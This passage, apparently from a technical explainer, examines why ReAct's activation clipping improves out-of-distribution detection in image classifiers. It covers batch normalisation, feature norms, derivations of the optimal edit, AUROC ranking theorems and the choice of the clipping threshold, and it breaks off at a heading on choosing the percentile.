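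Their explanation is that early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which occur in nearly all photographs, so ID and OOD images produce similar activations there and a cap affects both. Clipping early also changes the input to every later layer, and those layers were trained on unclipped activations. The activations of ID and OOD images differ most in the last group, which is followed only by the final linear layer.

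## Why do unfamiliar images produce unusually large activations?

Sun and colleagues designed ReAct after comparing how an ImageNet ResNet-50 responds to familiar and unfamiliar images. They averaged the activations of each of the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer over a set of images. On ImageNet images, the averages and standard deviations were nearly the same across units. On plant photographs from iNaturalist, the averages varied widely, and some were far higher than the rest.

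The units' average activations were positively skewed on all four OOD sets, meaning more units lay far above the typical value than far below it. Images of random noise also produced overly high activations, so the pattern doesn't depend on recognisable objects.

However, averages over a whole set can be misleading. The iNaturalist set contains only plants, so a unit that responds to leaves would have a high average on it even if none of its individual activations were unusual.

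Two later papers avoid this problem. In *VRA*, Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023) compared histograms of individual activations for ImageNet and several OOD sets. Very high and very low activations were both relatively more common in OOD images, while moderate activations were more typical of ID images. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) sorted each image's activations by size before averaging, so it didn't matter which units were active. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the largest activations were larger for OOD images than for ID images, and the small ones were smaller. A network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the opposite pattern. On ImageNet, unfamiliar images therefore seem to concentrate their activation in fewer units.

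### Batch normalisation and mismatched statistics

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation causes the pattern. This common training technique keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale. During training, the network estimates the mean and variance of each unit's values z over the training images. At test time, it uses the stored estimates to normalise every new image:

$$\text{BatchNorm}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z - E_{\text{in}}[z]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_{\text{in}}[z] + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

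Here E_in[z] and Var_in[z] are the stored mean and variance, γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learns for each unit, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On ID images, the normalised values have a mean of about β and a standard deviation of about γ. OOD images have a different mean and variance, so the formula does not centre their values at β.

For example, suppose a unit's values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the training images, with γ = 0.4 and β = 0.2. If the values average 4 on a set of OOD images, the normalised values average 0.2 + 0.4 × (4 − 2)/0.5 = 1.8. Normalising with the mean and variance from the OOD images instead would give an average of 0.2.

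A mismatch can also push a unit's values down, but the ReLU that follows keeps the average activation from falling below zero and sets no upper limit. This may explain part of the skew, whose cause Sun and colleagues leave open.

To test their explanation, they re-estimated the means and variances on a batch of OOD images and used these for the OOD images instead of the stored ones. The activations became regular, with nearly constant averages and standard deviations across units. Detection with the energy score also improved greatly, as these AUROC values show. (The paper's table for this test swaps the labels of SUN and Places, so the rows here follow its main results.)

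| OOD set | Stored statistics, no clipping | Stored statistics, clipping | Re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 96.22 | 99.59 |
| SUN | 85.89 | 94.20 | 99.09 |
| Places | 82.86 | 91.58 | 98.32 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 89.80 | 91.43 |

Clipping achieved between 56% and 70% of the oracle's improvement on each set. Sun and colleagues call the re-estimated version an oracle because it uses information that a real detector lacks. Collecting a batch of OOD images requires knowing which images are OOD, which is what the detector is meant to determine. A system could re-estimate the statistics on every incoming batch, but this would match the oracle only if no batch mixed OOD and in-distribution images, and it wouldn't help with images that arrive one at a time.

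They also describe the oracle as an upper bound on ReAct's performance, though this bound doesn't apply to other ways of editing activations. Xu and colleagues capped high activations, set very low ones to zero, and reached an AUROC of 95.62% on Textures while scoring each image separately.

The regular activations are weak evidence for the explanation, because they largely follow from the arithmetic. Normalising any set of images with its own statistics gives each unit a mean of β and a standard deviation of γ, whatever the images show. The rise in AUROC is more informative but has a similar weakness, because re-estimation removes any response that the images in a batch share, such as a strong response to leaves, and the ID images did not go through the same process. A batch of ImageNet images from a single class might also lose much of its score if the network normalised it with its own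 statistics. Sun and colleagues report no such comparison.

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each value by one fixed number and adds another, so an unusually high output requires an unusual input. The explanation therefore also leaves open why the values differ before normalisation. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation throughout, yet the pattern is weaker in its early layers, which suggests that the cause is what the later units have learned.

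### Networks without batch normalisation

If mismatched statistics were the whole cause, networks that store no such statistics would not show the pattern. Sun and colleagues therefore tested two ImageNet networks, one trained with group normalisation and the other with weight normalisation. Group normalisation calculates means and variances over groups of units within each image, so it never applies the training set's statistics to a new image. Weight normalisation rescales each unit's incoming weights and does not normalise the activations.

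Activations in these networks were also more erratic on OOD images than on ID images. Clipping reduced the FPR95 of the energy score on every test set:

| OOD set | Group norm., no clipping | Group norm., clipping | Weight norm., no clipping | Weight norm., clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 65.38 | 39.45 | 40.71 | 19.73 |
| SUN | 65.11 | 51.57 | 48.07 | 31.39 |
| Places | 65.46 | 52.78 | 50.92 | 42.34 |
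| Textures | 69.17 | 62.50 | 61.65 | 13.74 |
| Average | 66.28 | 51.58 | 50.34 | 26.80 |

Batch normalisation therefore cannot be the whole cause, though it may make the pattern stronger. The average fell by 14.7 points with group normalisation and 23.5 with weight normalisation, compared with 27.0 for the standard ResNet-50. But these are single networks that may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure how much batch normalisation contributes.

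The results on Textures varied most. Clipping lowered FPR95 by 47.9 points with weight normalisation but by only 6.7 with group normalisation, where AUROC fell from 83.22% to 81.76%.

Some further evidence suggests that the stored statistics matter. *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning* (2024) presents a training method in which the batch-normalisation layers also process OOD images. In the resulting network, the share of active units in the last ReLU layer clearly separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. However, the method also trains the network to produce larger activation vectors for ID images, which may explain part of the separation.

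For the other two networks, Sun and colleagues suggest a broader explanation, that training adapts a network to ID data, so its activations can be abnormal on anything else. This fits all three kinds of normalisation, but it doesn't imply that the abnormal activations will be high. It would also have to account for the opposite result on CIFAR-10, where ID images produce the largest activations.

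### The size of the whole activation vector

Other researchers have usually found that ID images tend to produce activation vectors with a larger norm, or overall size, than OOD images do. This seems to contradict the pattern behind ReAct.

In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) explain this finding by treating the norm, measured as the sum of the absolute activations, as a kind of confidence. They prove that under certain conditions this sum approaches the top logit of a "hidden classifier", built by replacing weights with +1 or −1 according to their sign. Training raises that logit for ID images. Unfamiliar images match the learned patterns less well, so they get a smaller sum.

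They tested the idea by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with different kinds of labels. Even with random labels, the norm separated OOD images from the training images, but it separated them from new ID images only when images with the same label had related content. When every image had the same label, the norm did not separate OOD images even from the training images.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trace the smaller norms to the weights. Each layer's weights amplify some combinations of inputs more than others. As they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 images, the inputs to each layer matched the amplified combinations less closely, and the signal shrank in the later layers. They found the same trend in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation, and in an ImageNet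 ResNet-50 shown sketches and artistic renditions. Most of these images show familiar classes under changed conditions, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar classes.

An image can have a small norm and still have a few large activations. Suppose an ID image has activations of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and an OOD image has 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The ID image has the larger sum, 2.6 against 2.0, but only the OOD image has an activation above a clipping threshold of 1. Guglielmo and Masana found this kind of difference on ImageNet. An explanation of the small norm can therefore be correct without explaining the large activations.

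Park and colleagues' account fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet. In their CIFAR-10 network, ID images activated fewer units than OOD images but produced a larger norm, so the active units must have responded more strongly to ID images on average.

Unfamiliar images can also have larger norms. Kang and colleagues tested a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces made the norm smaller, but scattering noisy pixels over them made it larger and raised the predicted ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An ImageNet classifier could similarly produce a large norm if an unfamiliar object has a texture or shape that the network associates with one of its classes. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) also reports norms that violate the assumption behind norm-based detectors, and *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in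 Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unrecognisable images can activate a network's filters.

### Weights and directions that training leaves free

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and Li calculated each unit's contribution to the airplane logit by multiplying its activation by its weight for the airplane class. On pictures of airplanes, only some of the units contributed much. On OOD images, many other units contributed too, by amounts that varied widely between images. These extra contributions can add up to a high logit by chance.

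This explains how irrelevant activations can reach the output, but those activations need not be unusually large. The problems of irrelevant and unusually large activations seem to overlap only in part, since treating both worked better than treating either alone. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, average FPR95 was 31.43% with clipping, 34.75% with the less important weights removed, and 27.25% with both.

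Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that some changes in the activations do not affect the training loss. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate units but only 1,000 ImageNet logits, so the activations can vary in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. For example, if two units have the same weight as each other for every class, activations of 0.9 and 0.9 give the same logits, and therefore the same loss, as 1.8 and 0.

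This freedom helps explain why unusual activations can persist through training, but it cannot by itself explain overconfidence, since the logits stay the same. But clipping at a threshold of 1 leaves the pair 0.9 and 0.9 unchanged while reducing 1.8 to 1, which lowers the logit. Zöngür and colleagues consider this inconsistency undesirable and remove directions that have little effect on the output before editing the activations. The inconsistency could help ReAct, though, if OOD images more often concentrate their activation in one unit.

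Another direction in activation space raises all the logits equally, so it changes the energy score but not the loss. In many of the networks examined, the final layer responds only weakly to this direction, which limits how much an unusual activation can raise the score this way.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* that large activations do harm because extreme values are rare in training, so the classifier has few examples to learn from and its output for them is less reliable. They used the stored batch-normalisation parameters to limit each unit to its own typical range. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.16% to 27.11%, while ReAct reduced it to 32.22%. This shows that a separate range for each unit can work better than one cap for all, but it is only indirect evidence that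 rarity explains the harm, because any limit that lowers the scores of OOD images more than those of ID images would also improve detection.

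## Why should capping large activations separate familiar from unfamiliar images?

Sun and colleagues argue that a cap removes more activation from OOD images than from ID images, so OOD scores fall further. They derive this from a statistical model of a single unit, and the result holds for average activations under the model's assumptions. But a detector depends on how images rank by score, and a difference in averages does not determine that ranking.

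### The original derivation

In the model, a unit's activation on ID images is a random draw from a rectified Gaussian, a normal distribution with negative values replaced by zero, as a ReLU does. Every unit has the same centre μ and spread σ. This matches Sun and colleagues' finding that the average and standard deviation of activations on ImageNet images are nearly constant across units.

Sun and colleagues model activations on OOD images in two stages. Each unit has its own centre, which depends on the OOD set, and its activations scatter around that centre. The distribution of these centres was positively skewed on all four OOD sets. Averaging over the possible centres gives one skewed distribution shared by all units. Before the ReLU, they model this distribution as an epsilon-skew-normal, which joins two half-bells at μ. The left half has spread (1 + ε)σ and the right half (1 − ε)σ,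 so a negative skew parameter ε stretches the distribution to the right. With ε = −0.4, 70% of draws fall above μ, and the right half is 1.4 times as wide as that of an unskewed bell.

Clipping removes z − c from an activation z above the threshold c and nothing from the others. If c is above μ, only the right half of the distribution matters. Integrating z − c over the part above c gives the average reduction. With d = c − μ and s = (1 − ε)σ, the result is

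$$E[z - \min(z, c)] = (1-\epsilon)\left[\, s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right) - d\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)\right)\right]$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. Setting ε = 0 gives the formula for ID images. Skew raises the reduction in two ways. More of the draws fall on the right-hand side, which gives the factor in front, and those draws also spread further, which increases s.

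Suppose μ = 0.5, c = 1, and ID images have a spread of 0.5 and no skew. Then d/s = 1, and the average reduction is 0.5 × 0.242 − 0.5 × 0.159, or about 0.042. The other rows are possible OOD distributions with the same centre.

| Spread σ | Skew ε | Share above c | Mean before clipping | Mean after clipping | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ID) | 0 | 16% | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 33% | 0.823 | 0.686 | 0.137 |
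| 1 | 0 | 31% | 0.698 | 0.500 | 0.198 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% | 1.179 | 0.698 | 0.481 |

Skew alone more than triples the amount that clipping removes, and doubling the spread raises it almost fivefold. With both, clipping removes more than eleven times as much from OOD activations as from ID activations. Under this model, ReAct should therefore work best when OOD activations vary widely and are skewed towards high values, as they were on ImageNet.

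The two columns of means are less encouraging, because in this model OOD images have the higher average activation before clipping and at least as high an average afterwards. If skew is the only difference between the two groups, no cap can bring the OOD average below the ID average, because an OOD activation is more likely than an ID activation to exceed any given level, and a cap never reverses the order of two values. Clipping only narrows the difference, from 0.281 to 0.186 in the second row. With extra spread and no skew, the averages are equal at c = 1, and a slightly lower cap would put the OOD average below the ID average.

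In real detectors, the energy score is usually higher for ID images even without clipping, probably because a picture of a zebra strongly activates the units that have large positive weights for "zebra". The model leaves this out, since it draws every unit's activation from the same distribution whatever the unit's weights. So the derivation gives a reason for clipping to lower OOD scores relative to ID scores, but it doesn't explain why ID scores were higher in the first place.

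### From activations to logits

The final layer is linear, so the average fall in a logit is the weighted sum of the average falls in the activations. Let δ be the extra reduction for OOD images, such as 0.137 − 0.042 = 0.095 in the second row of the table. If δ is the same in every unit, the logit for class k falls further on OOD images than on ID images by

$$\delta \sum_i w_{k,i}$$

This is positive if the weights for class k have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues assume positive sums for all classes and an equal δ.

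An equal δ follows from averaging over many possible OOD sets, which makes the units interchangeable. But a detector is used on particular images, and some units can be far more active on these than others, as they were on the plant photographs. When the reductions differ between units, a positive sum of weights does not guarantee that clipping lowers the logit more on OOD images than on ID images. Suppose a class has weights of 3 and −1 for two units, which sum to 2. An extra reduction of 0.5 in each unit on OOD images lowers the logit by an extra 1. But if the whole extra reduction of 1 occurs in the second unit, the logit on OOD images ends up 1 higher relative to ID images.

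Sun and colleagues say that they can assume positive sums without loss of generality, because adding a positive constant to every weight changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the predicted label. That is correct, but it does change the energy score. Adding a to every weight adds a times the image's total activation to every logit, and so to the score:

$$S_{\text{new}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) + a \sum_i \bar{h}_i(x)$$

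The total differs between images, so their ranking can change. The assumption is harmless for MSP but restrictive for the recommended energy score.

In the earlier worked example, the weights for class B sum to 0, so the condition fails. Adding 1 to every weight satisfies the condition and leaves the ID image's top probability at 99.88%. But it raises the energy scores after clipping, from 5.10 to 7.80 for the ID image and from 2.25 to 3.65 for the OOD image. This helps here because the ID image has the larger total activation, but it would hurt if the OOD image did.

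Sun and colleagues note that positive sums are sufficient but not necessary, and their main experiments don't impose them. They report, without giving figures, that adding a constant to the weights before applying ReAct helps detection, which they take as support for the analysis. This evidence is ambiguous because the total activation can be a useful score by itself. Xu and colleagues deliberately add a similar total to the energy score in one variant of their method.

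The derivation also explains little about MSP. If the weight sums are equal across classes, clipping lowers every logit by the same extra amount and the softmax probabilities stay the same. Yet clipping also improved detection with MSP on ImageNet, so it must change the gaps between logits in a useful way. Those changes depend on which units exceed the cap and what their weights are, which a model with interchangeable units cannot represent.

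Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, accounted for the weights by measuring contributions instead of modelling them. They divided the range of activations into 100 equal intervals. For each image, they multiplied every activation by its weight for the top class, then summed the products within each interval to get that interval's contribution to the top logit.

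Next, they looked for the multipliers, one per interval, that would raise the average top logit of ID images furthest above that of OOD images, with a fixed limit on the multipliers' overall size. The best multipliers are proportional to the ID contributions minus the OOD contributions, so an interval that contributes more to the top logit on OOD images than on ID images gets a negative multiplier.

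Clipping also multiplies each activation z by a factor, which is 1 up to the cap c and c/z above it. For a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist as OOD data, the best multipliers followed a similar curve. This is better evidence than the derivation provides that shrinking large activations suits a real network's weights. But Zhao and colleagues rescaled the curves before comparing them, so only the shapes agree. They also used only plant images as OOD data and assumed that the weights of the top class stay the same after the edit. The curves differ at low values, where the best multipliers reverse the sign of activations and clipping leaves them unchanged.

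### The edit that widens the gap most

Xu and colleagues asked whether a cap is the best way to widen the gap between the ID and OOD averages. They considered any function g(z) that replaces an activation z with a new value, and chose it to minimise

$$E_{\text{in}}\big[(g(z) - z)^2\big] - 2\lambda\,\big(E_{\text{in}}[g(z)] - E_{\text{out}}[g(z)]\big)$$

The first term penalises changes to ID activations, and the second rewards a wide gap. λ sets how much the gap counts and is unrelated to the detection threshold.

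Let p_in(z) and p_out(z) be the densities of activations on ID and OOD images, that is, how common each value is in the two groups. The objective is then an integral over z:

$$\int \Big[(g(z)-z)^2\,p_{\text{in}}(z) - 2\lambda\, g(z)\,\big(p_{\text{in}}(z) - p_{\text{out}}(z)\big)\Big]\,dz$$

The function can take any value at each z, so it is enough to minimise the expression in brackets separately at each point. Setting its derivative with respect to g to zero gives

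$$2\,(g(z) - z)\,p_{\text{in}}(z) = 2\lambda\,\big(p_{\text{in}}(z) - p_{\text{out}}(z)\big)$$

and dividing by 2p_in(z) gives the optimal edit:

$$g(z) = z + \lambda\,\frac{p_{\text{in}}(z) - p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}$$

Xu and colleagues reach the same formula through the calculus of variations, by requiring that no small change to g improves the objective.

The formula lowers an activation where its value is more common on OOD images than on ID images, and raises it where the value is less common. Clipping lowers every activation above c, so it moves them in the same direction as the formula if the OOD density exceeds the ID density throughout that range. A few very large OOD activations would not be enough, because if values between c and those extremes were still more common on ID images, clipping would lower many activations that the formula would raise.

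In the skewed Gaussian model with a spread of 0.5 and ε = −0.4, the condition holds for every value above 0.5. The ratio of OOD to ID density is 1.28 at an activation of 1, 2.66 at 1.5 and 9.06 at 2. With λ = 0.1, the optimal edit changes these activations to 0.97, 1.33 and 1.19, whereas a cap at 1 would set all three to 1. The optimal edited value eventually falls as the activation rises because the largest activations are the strongest evidence that an image is OOD.

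Clipping can never be exactly optimal by this standard. Each density has a total area of 1, so if the OOD density is higher at large values, the ID density must be higher somewhere else, and the formula raises activations there. As long as ID activations can take every value that OOD activations take, the increases and decreases cancel on ID data:

$$E_{\text{in}}[g(z)] = E_{\text{in}}[z] + \lambda\,(1 - 1) = E_{\text{in}}[z]$$

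The optimal edit thus leaves the ID average where it was and widens the gap entirely by lowering the OOD average. Clipping lowers both.

With the densities Xu and colleagues estimated from their ImageNet histograms, the formula lowers very small and very large activations and raises those in between. Clipping only lowers the very large ones, and they designed their detector, VRA, to imitate more of the optimal edit.

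They also measured how well the optimal edit detects OOD images when the densities are known. The average FPR95 on ImageNet was 3.50% with histograms of all the ID and OOD images, and 13.09% with histograms of a random 1% of them. The gap suggests that the full histograms partly fitted chance details of the test images. No real detector has even the 1% sample, since collecting it requires knowing which images are OOD. Still, 13.09% is less than half of ReAct's 31.43%, so a network's individual activations hold much more useful information than a single cap can use.

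### A wider gap can come with a worse ranking

In all these arguments, the measure of success is the gap between averages. Zhao and colleagues question this measure because multiplying every activation by 10 makes the gap between average top logits ten times as wide, apart from the constant terms, but leaves the images in the same order. The limit on the size of the multipliers rules out this scaling, as does the penalty that Xu and colleagues place on changes to ID activations, but neither ensures that a wider gap improves the ranking.

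The ranking can even get worse. Suppose an edit changes the scores of two ID images and two OOD images as follows.

| Image | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| ID image 1 | 8 | 8 |
| ID image 2 | 5 | 3 |
| OOD image 1 | 4 | 4 |
| OOD image 2 | 2 | −2 |

The average score falls by 1 for ID images and by 2 for OOD images, so the gap widens from 3.5 to 4.5. But AUROC drops from 100% to 75% because the second ID image now scores below the first OOD image. Most of the extra reduction goes to an OOD image that already had the lowest score, so it can't improve the ranking.

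Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove several theorems about when an edit improves AUROC. They call a pair of one ID and one OOD image corrected if the edit puts it in the right order, and spoiled if the edit puts it in the wrong order. When no scores are tied,

$$\Delta\text{AUROC} = P(\text{corrected}) - P(\text{spoiled})$$

In the example, the edit corrects the order of none of the four pairs and reverses one that was correct, so AUROC falls by 25 points. Moving a score changes AUROC only if it passes another score.

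They then consider small edits. Let s(x) be the original score, and let the edited score be approximately s(x) + η·r(x), where r(x) is how quickly the image's score changes and η is the size of the edit. Under some smoothness conditions,

$$\left.\frac{d\,\text{AUROC}}{d\eta}\right|_{\eta=0} = p_0 \; E\big[\,r(x_{\text{in}}) - r(x_{\text{out}}) \;\big|\; s(x_{\text{in}}) = s(x_{\text{out}})\,\big]$$

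where p_0 is the density of pairs whose scores differ by zero. Only pairs with equal scores count, because a tiny edit cannot reorder any others. The average of r(x_in) − r(x_out) over all pairs is what determines the change in the gap, and it can have the opposite sign.

The theorem can be applied to clipping by imagining the cap being lowered a little, from c to c − η. Every activation above the cap falls by a further η, and the energy score changes at the rate

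$$r(x) = -\sum_{i:\,h_i(x) > c}\;\sum_k \bar{p}_k(x)\, w_{k,i}$$

where the inner sum is the unit's average weight over the classes, using the softmax probabilities after clipping. If the smoothness conditions hold, lowering the cap improves AUROC when this rate is more negative for OOD images than for ID images with the same score. Roughly, the OOD images need more capped units that support their predicted classes. The skewed Gaussian derivation doesn't address this condition, since it averages over all images, including OOD images that the detector already rejects easily.

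No edit can improve AUROC on every possible test. If an edit reverses or ties even one correctly ordered pair of familiar and unfamiliar images, AUROC falls on a test made up of just those two images. An edit that preserves the order of all images avoids this, but it cannot raise AUROC except by breaking ties. Any explanation of why clipping helps therefore has to assume something about the OOD images, and the losses on LSUN-Crop show that the assumption can fail.

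Wang and Xiao tested edits other than clipping. One moved each image's activation vector towards those of training images and kept the highest score along the way, so no score could fall. On held-out images with ImageNet as ID data, the version they selected raised AUROC from 71.79% to 72.93%. With the same settings, AUROC fell by 1.43 points on CIFAR-10, 0.42 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. In all nine runs on these three datasets, the edit caused more pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images to be ranked wrongly than it corrected.

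Another experiment used a small edit whose effect on each score could be calculated. Averaged over all pairs, the calculation predicted an improvement in all five settings, but average AUROC fell in three. Averaged over only the 5% of pairs with the closest scores, it correctly predicted whether AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs. The falls were all smaller than 0.03 points, so the experiment supports the theorem about the direction of small changes but has little bearing on an edit as large as ReAct's.

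### Less spread with a narrower gap

Guglielmo and Masana provide more direct evidence on edits that resemble clipping. Their method, RAS, sorts an image's activations by size and replaces each with the average ID activation of the same rank. To find out which changes matter, they also tested a version that only lowers activations. For example, if an image's tenth-largest activation is above the average tenth-largest activation on ID images, this version reduces it to that average. It leaves activations below the average for their rank unchanged.

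The next table gives the effect on the energy score. The OOD figures are averages over five or six test sets.

| ID dataset | Change in ID mean | Change in OOD mean | ID standard deviation | OOD standard deviation | Change in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.63 | −0.09 | 1.51 → 1.05 | 1.69 → 1.42 | +1.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.13 | −0.19 | 3.75 → 2.35 | 1.90 → 1.54 | +1.16 |
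| ImageNet-200 | −1.62 | −0.22 | 4.57 → 2.62 | 2.23 → 1.75 | +1.01 |
| ImageNet | −0.99 | −0.47 | 4.38 → 3.29 | 2.48 → 1.96 | +2.01 |

On all four datasets, the average score fell more for ID images than for OOD images. The original derivation predicts the opposite for clipping, yet detection improved. AUROC rose in all 22 individual comparisons, although the smallest gain was only 0.03 points.

Guglielmo and Masana attribute the improvement mainly to the reduced variance of the scores. A rough calculation for ImageNet shows that this is plausible. If both groups of scores followed normal distributions, AUROC would be

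$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores. The ID mean fell from 17.16 to 16.16 and the OOD mean from 12.31 to 11.85, which narrowed the gap from 4.85 to 4.31. With the original standard deviations, the narrower gap would lower AUROC from 83.2% to 80.4%. With the reduced ones, AUROC would rise to 87.0%. The predicted gain of 3.8 points is larger than the actual 2.0, but the lower spread is more than enough to offset the narrower gap.

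Reducing the variance of the scores does not by itself improve the ranking. Lowering the scores of the highest-ranked ID images would reduce both the mean and the variance of the ID group, but AUROC would not change if those images stayed above every OOD image. For AUROC to rise, some OOD images must drop below ID images that they previously outranked. Both effects may contribute to the results. ID images with very high scores may lose the most, which lowers the ID average with little effect on AUROC, while OOD images with unusually high scores drop below ordinary ID images. This is a guess, because Guglielmo and Masana do not report which images moved and did not vary the spread separately from the means.

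The edit also differs from clipping because its limit depends on an activation's rank, whereas ReAct uses the same cap for every activation. If the average largest activation on ID images is 3, the edit leaves an image's largest activation of 2 unchanged, but ReAct with a cap of 1 would reduce it to 1. The edit may reduce a mid-ranked activation of 0.6 to 0.4, while ReAct would leave it unchanged. Clipping could therefore affect the means differently, so the ablation doesn't disprove the claim that clipping lowers OOD scores more than ID scores on average. It does show that lowering excess activations can improve detection even when OOD scores don't fall more on average.

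Guglielmo and Masana also tested the reverse edit, raising activations that were below the average for their rank and leaving the others unchanged. On ImageNet, this increased AUROC by 2.17 points, slightly more than lowering activations did. It was less dependable, and AUROC fell in five of the 22 comparisons. Even so, excessive activation cannot be the whole problem if an edit that leaves every large activation unchanged works about as well on ImageNet.

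If spread matters as well as the average, a theory of these edits should compare whole distributions. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Its objective rewards a large divergence between edited ID and OOD activations, and penalises any information the edited activations keep about the original ones, except information about whether the image is OOD. The paper assumes that units are independent and ID activations are normally distributed, then calculates the best edit for three kinds of OOD distribution.

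With a strong penalty, the best edit levelled off at high values for all three OOD distributions, much as clipping does. With a weak penalty, it turned downwards, like the optimal edit of Xu and colleagues in the Gaussian example. For the two OOD distributions with more extreme values, the best edit also set small activations to zero. Mondal and colleagues found that noisier OOD sets benefit from a stronger penalty, and conclude that clipping mainly reduces noise. This support for clipping is limited because the strength of the penalty is a free choice, and only some choices make the best edit level off.

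Editing an activation cannot increase the divergence between its ID and OOD distributions, because processing a number cannot add information about where it came from. Clipping at 1 destroys information, since activations of 1.5 and 4 both become 1. It can improve detection only because the energy score uses that information poorly. The score multiplies each activation by weights learned for distinguishing the known classes, so a very large activation can count as strong evidence for a class even when values that large are more common on images that belong to none of them.

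## How is the clipping threshold chosen, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Sun and colleagues tried seven values of the clipping percentile p on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The detection figures below are averages over the four OOD test sets. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet images the network labels correctly when it also uses the clipped activations for classification.

| Percentile p | Threshold c | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
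|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

Detection is best at p = 90, but most of the benefit comes from clipping very few activations. At p = 99, ReAct clips about 20 of the 2,048 activations in an average ID image and achieves half of the total reduction in FPR95. At p = 95, it achieves 85% of that reduction.

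Clipping too much is riskier than clipping too little. Raising c moves the detector toward the unclipped energy score, so at worst the gain disappears. If c is too low, however, detection can be worse than without clipping, with FPR95 16 points higher at p = 65. A slightly high threshold is therefore safer when the right value for a similar network is uncertain.

### What happens at the two ends

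At the high end, few activations exceed the threshold, so the logits barely change and most of the overconfidence remains. At the low end, clipping removes the differences between activations that the classifier needs. With c = 0.06, about 90% of ID activations become exactly 0.06. If the activations below the threshold are small enough to ignore, the logit for class k is roughly

$$\bar{f}_k(x) \approx b_k + c \sum_{i:\,h_i(x) > c} w_{k,i}$$

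This depends on which units exceed the threshold but not on how strongly they respond. Accuracy drops to 1.22%, still above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, and AUROC is close to chance.

Zhu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between variance and bias. Their method limits each unit's value, before the ReLU, to within λ standard deviations of its mean. (This λ is unrelated to the detection threshold.) If the values on ID images follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the limits reduce their variance from σ² to σ²C(λ), where

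$$C(\lambda) = 2\Phi(\lambda) - 1 - 2\lambda\,\phi(\lambda) + 2\lambda^2\,(1-\Phi(\lambda))$$

The limits also change the average activation after the ReLU. If the lower limit is at or below zero, only the upper one matters, and the change is

$$\sigma\,\big[\lambda\,(1-\Phi(\lambda)) - \phi(\lambda)\big]$$

At λ = 2, 92% of the variance remains and the average falls by 0.008σ. At λ = 1, 52% of the variance remains and the average falls by 0.083σ. Zhu and colleagues argue that lower variance makes the scores of unusual ID images less extreme, while a large bias distorts the activations until the detector can no longer recognise OOD images. Their explanation fits the shape of the results, but it can't predict the best threshold because neither formula takes OOD images into account.

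### The loss of accuracy and how to avoid it

At p = 90, accuracy falls by 1.33 percentage points. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the model misclassifies at least 665 that it classified correctly without clipping. The small rise at p = 99 amounts to about 20 images, too few to count as an improvement.

Sun and colleagues suggest taking the class label from the original activations, which avoids this loss. Accuracy then stays at 75.08% whatever the threshold, so a developer can choose p solely to improve the detection of out-of-distribution images. Zhang and colleagues accordingly list the same accuracy in their benchmark, 76.18%, for a ResNet-50 with ReAct as with any other post-hoc method.

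The remedy preserves the classifier's accuracy, but the system still loses some correct answers. If the detector accepts 95% of ID images, the other 5% get no label. With a classifier that is right 75.08% of the time, the system accepts and correctly labels between 70.08% and 75.08% of ID images. The figure is near the top of that range if the classifier would have mislabeled most of the rejected images. Any detector set to accept 95% of ID images causes this loss, with or without clipping.

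### Choosing p without the test images

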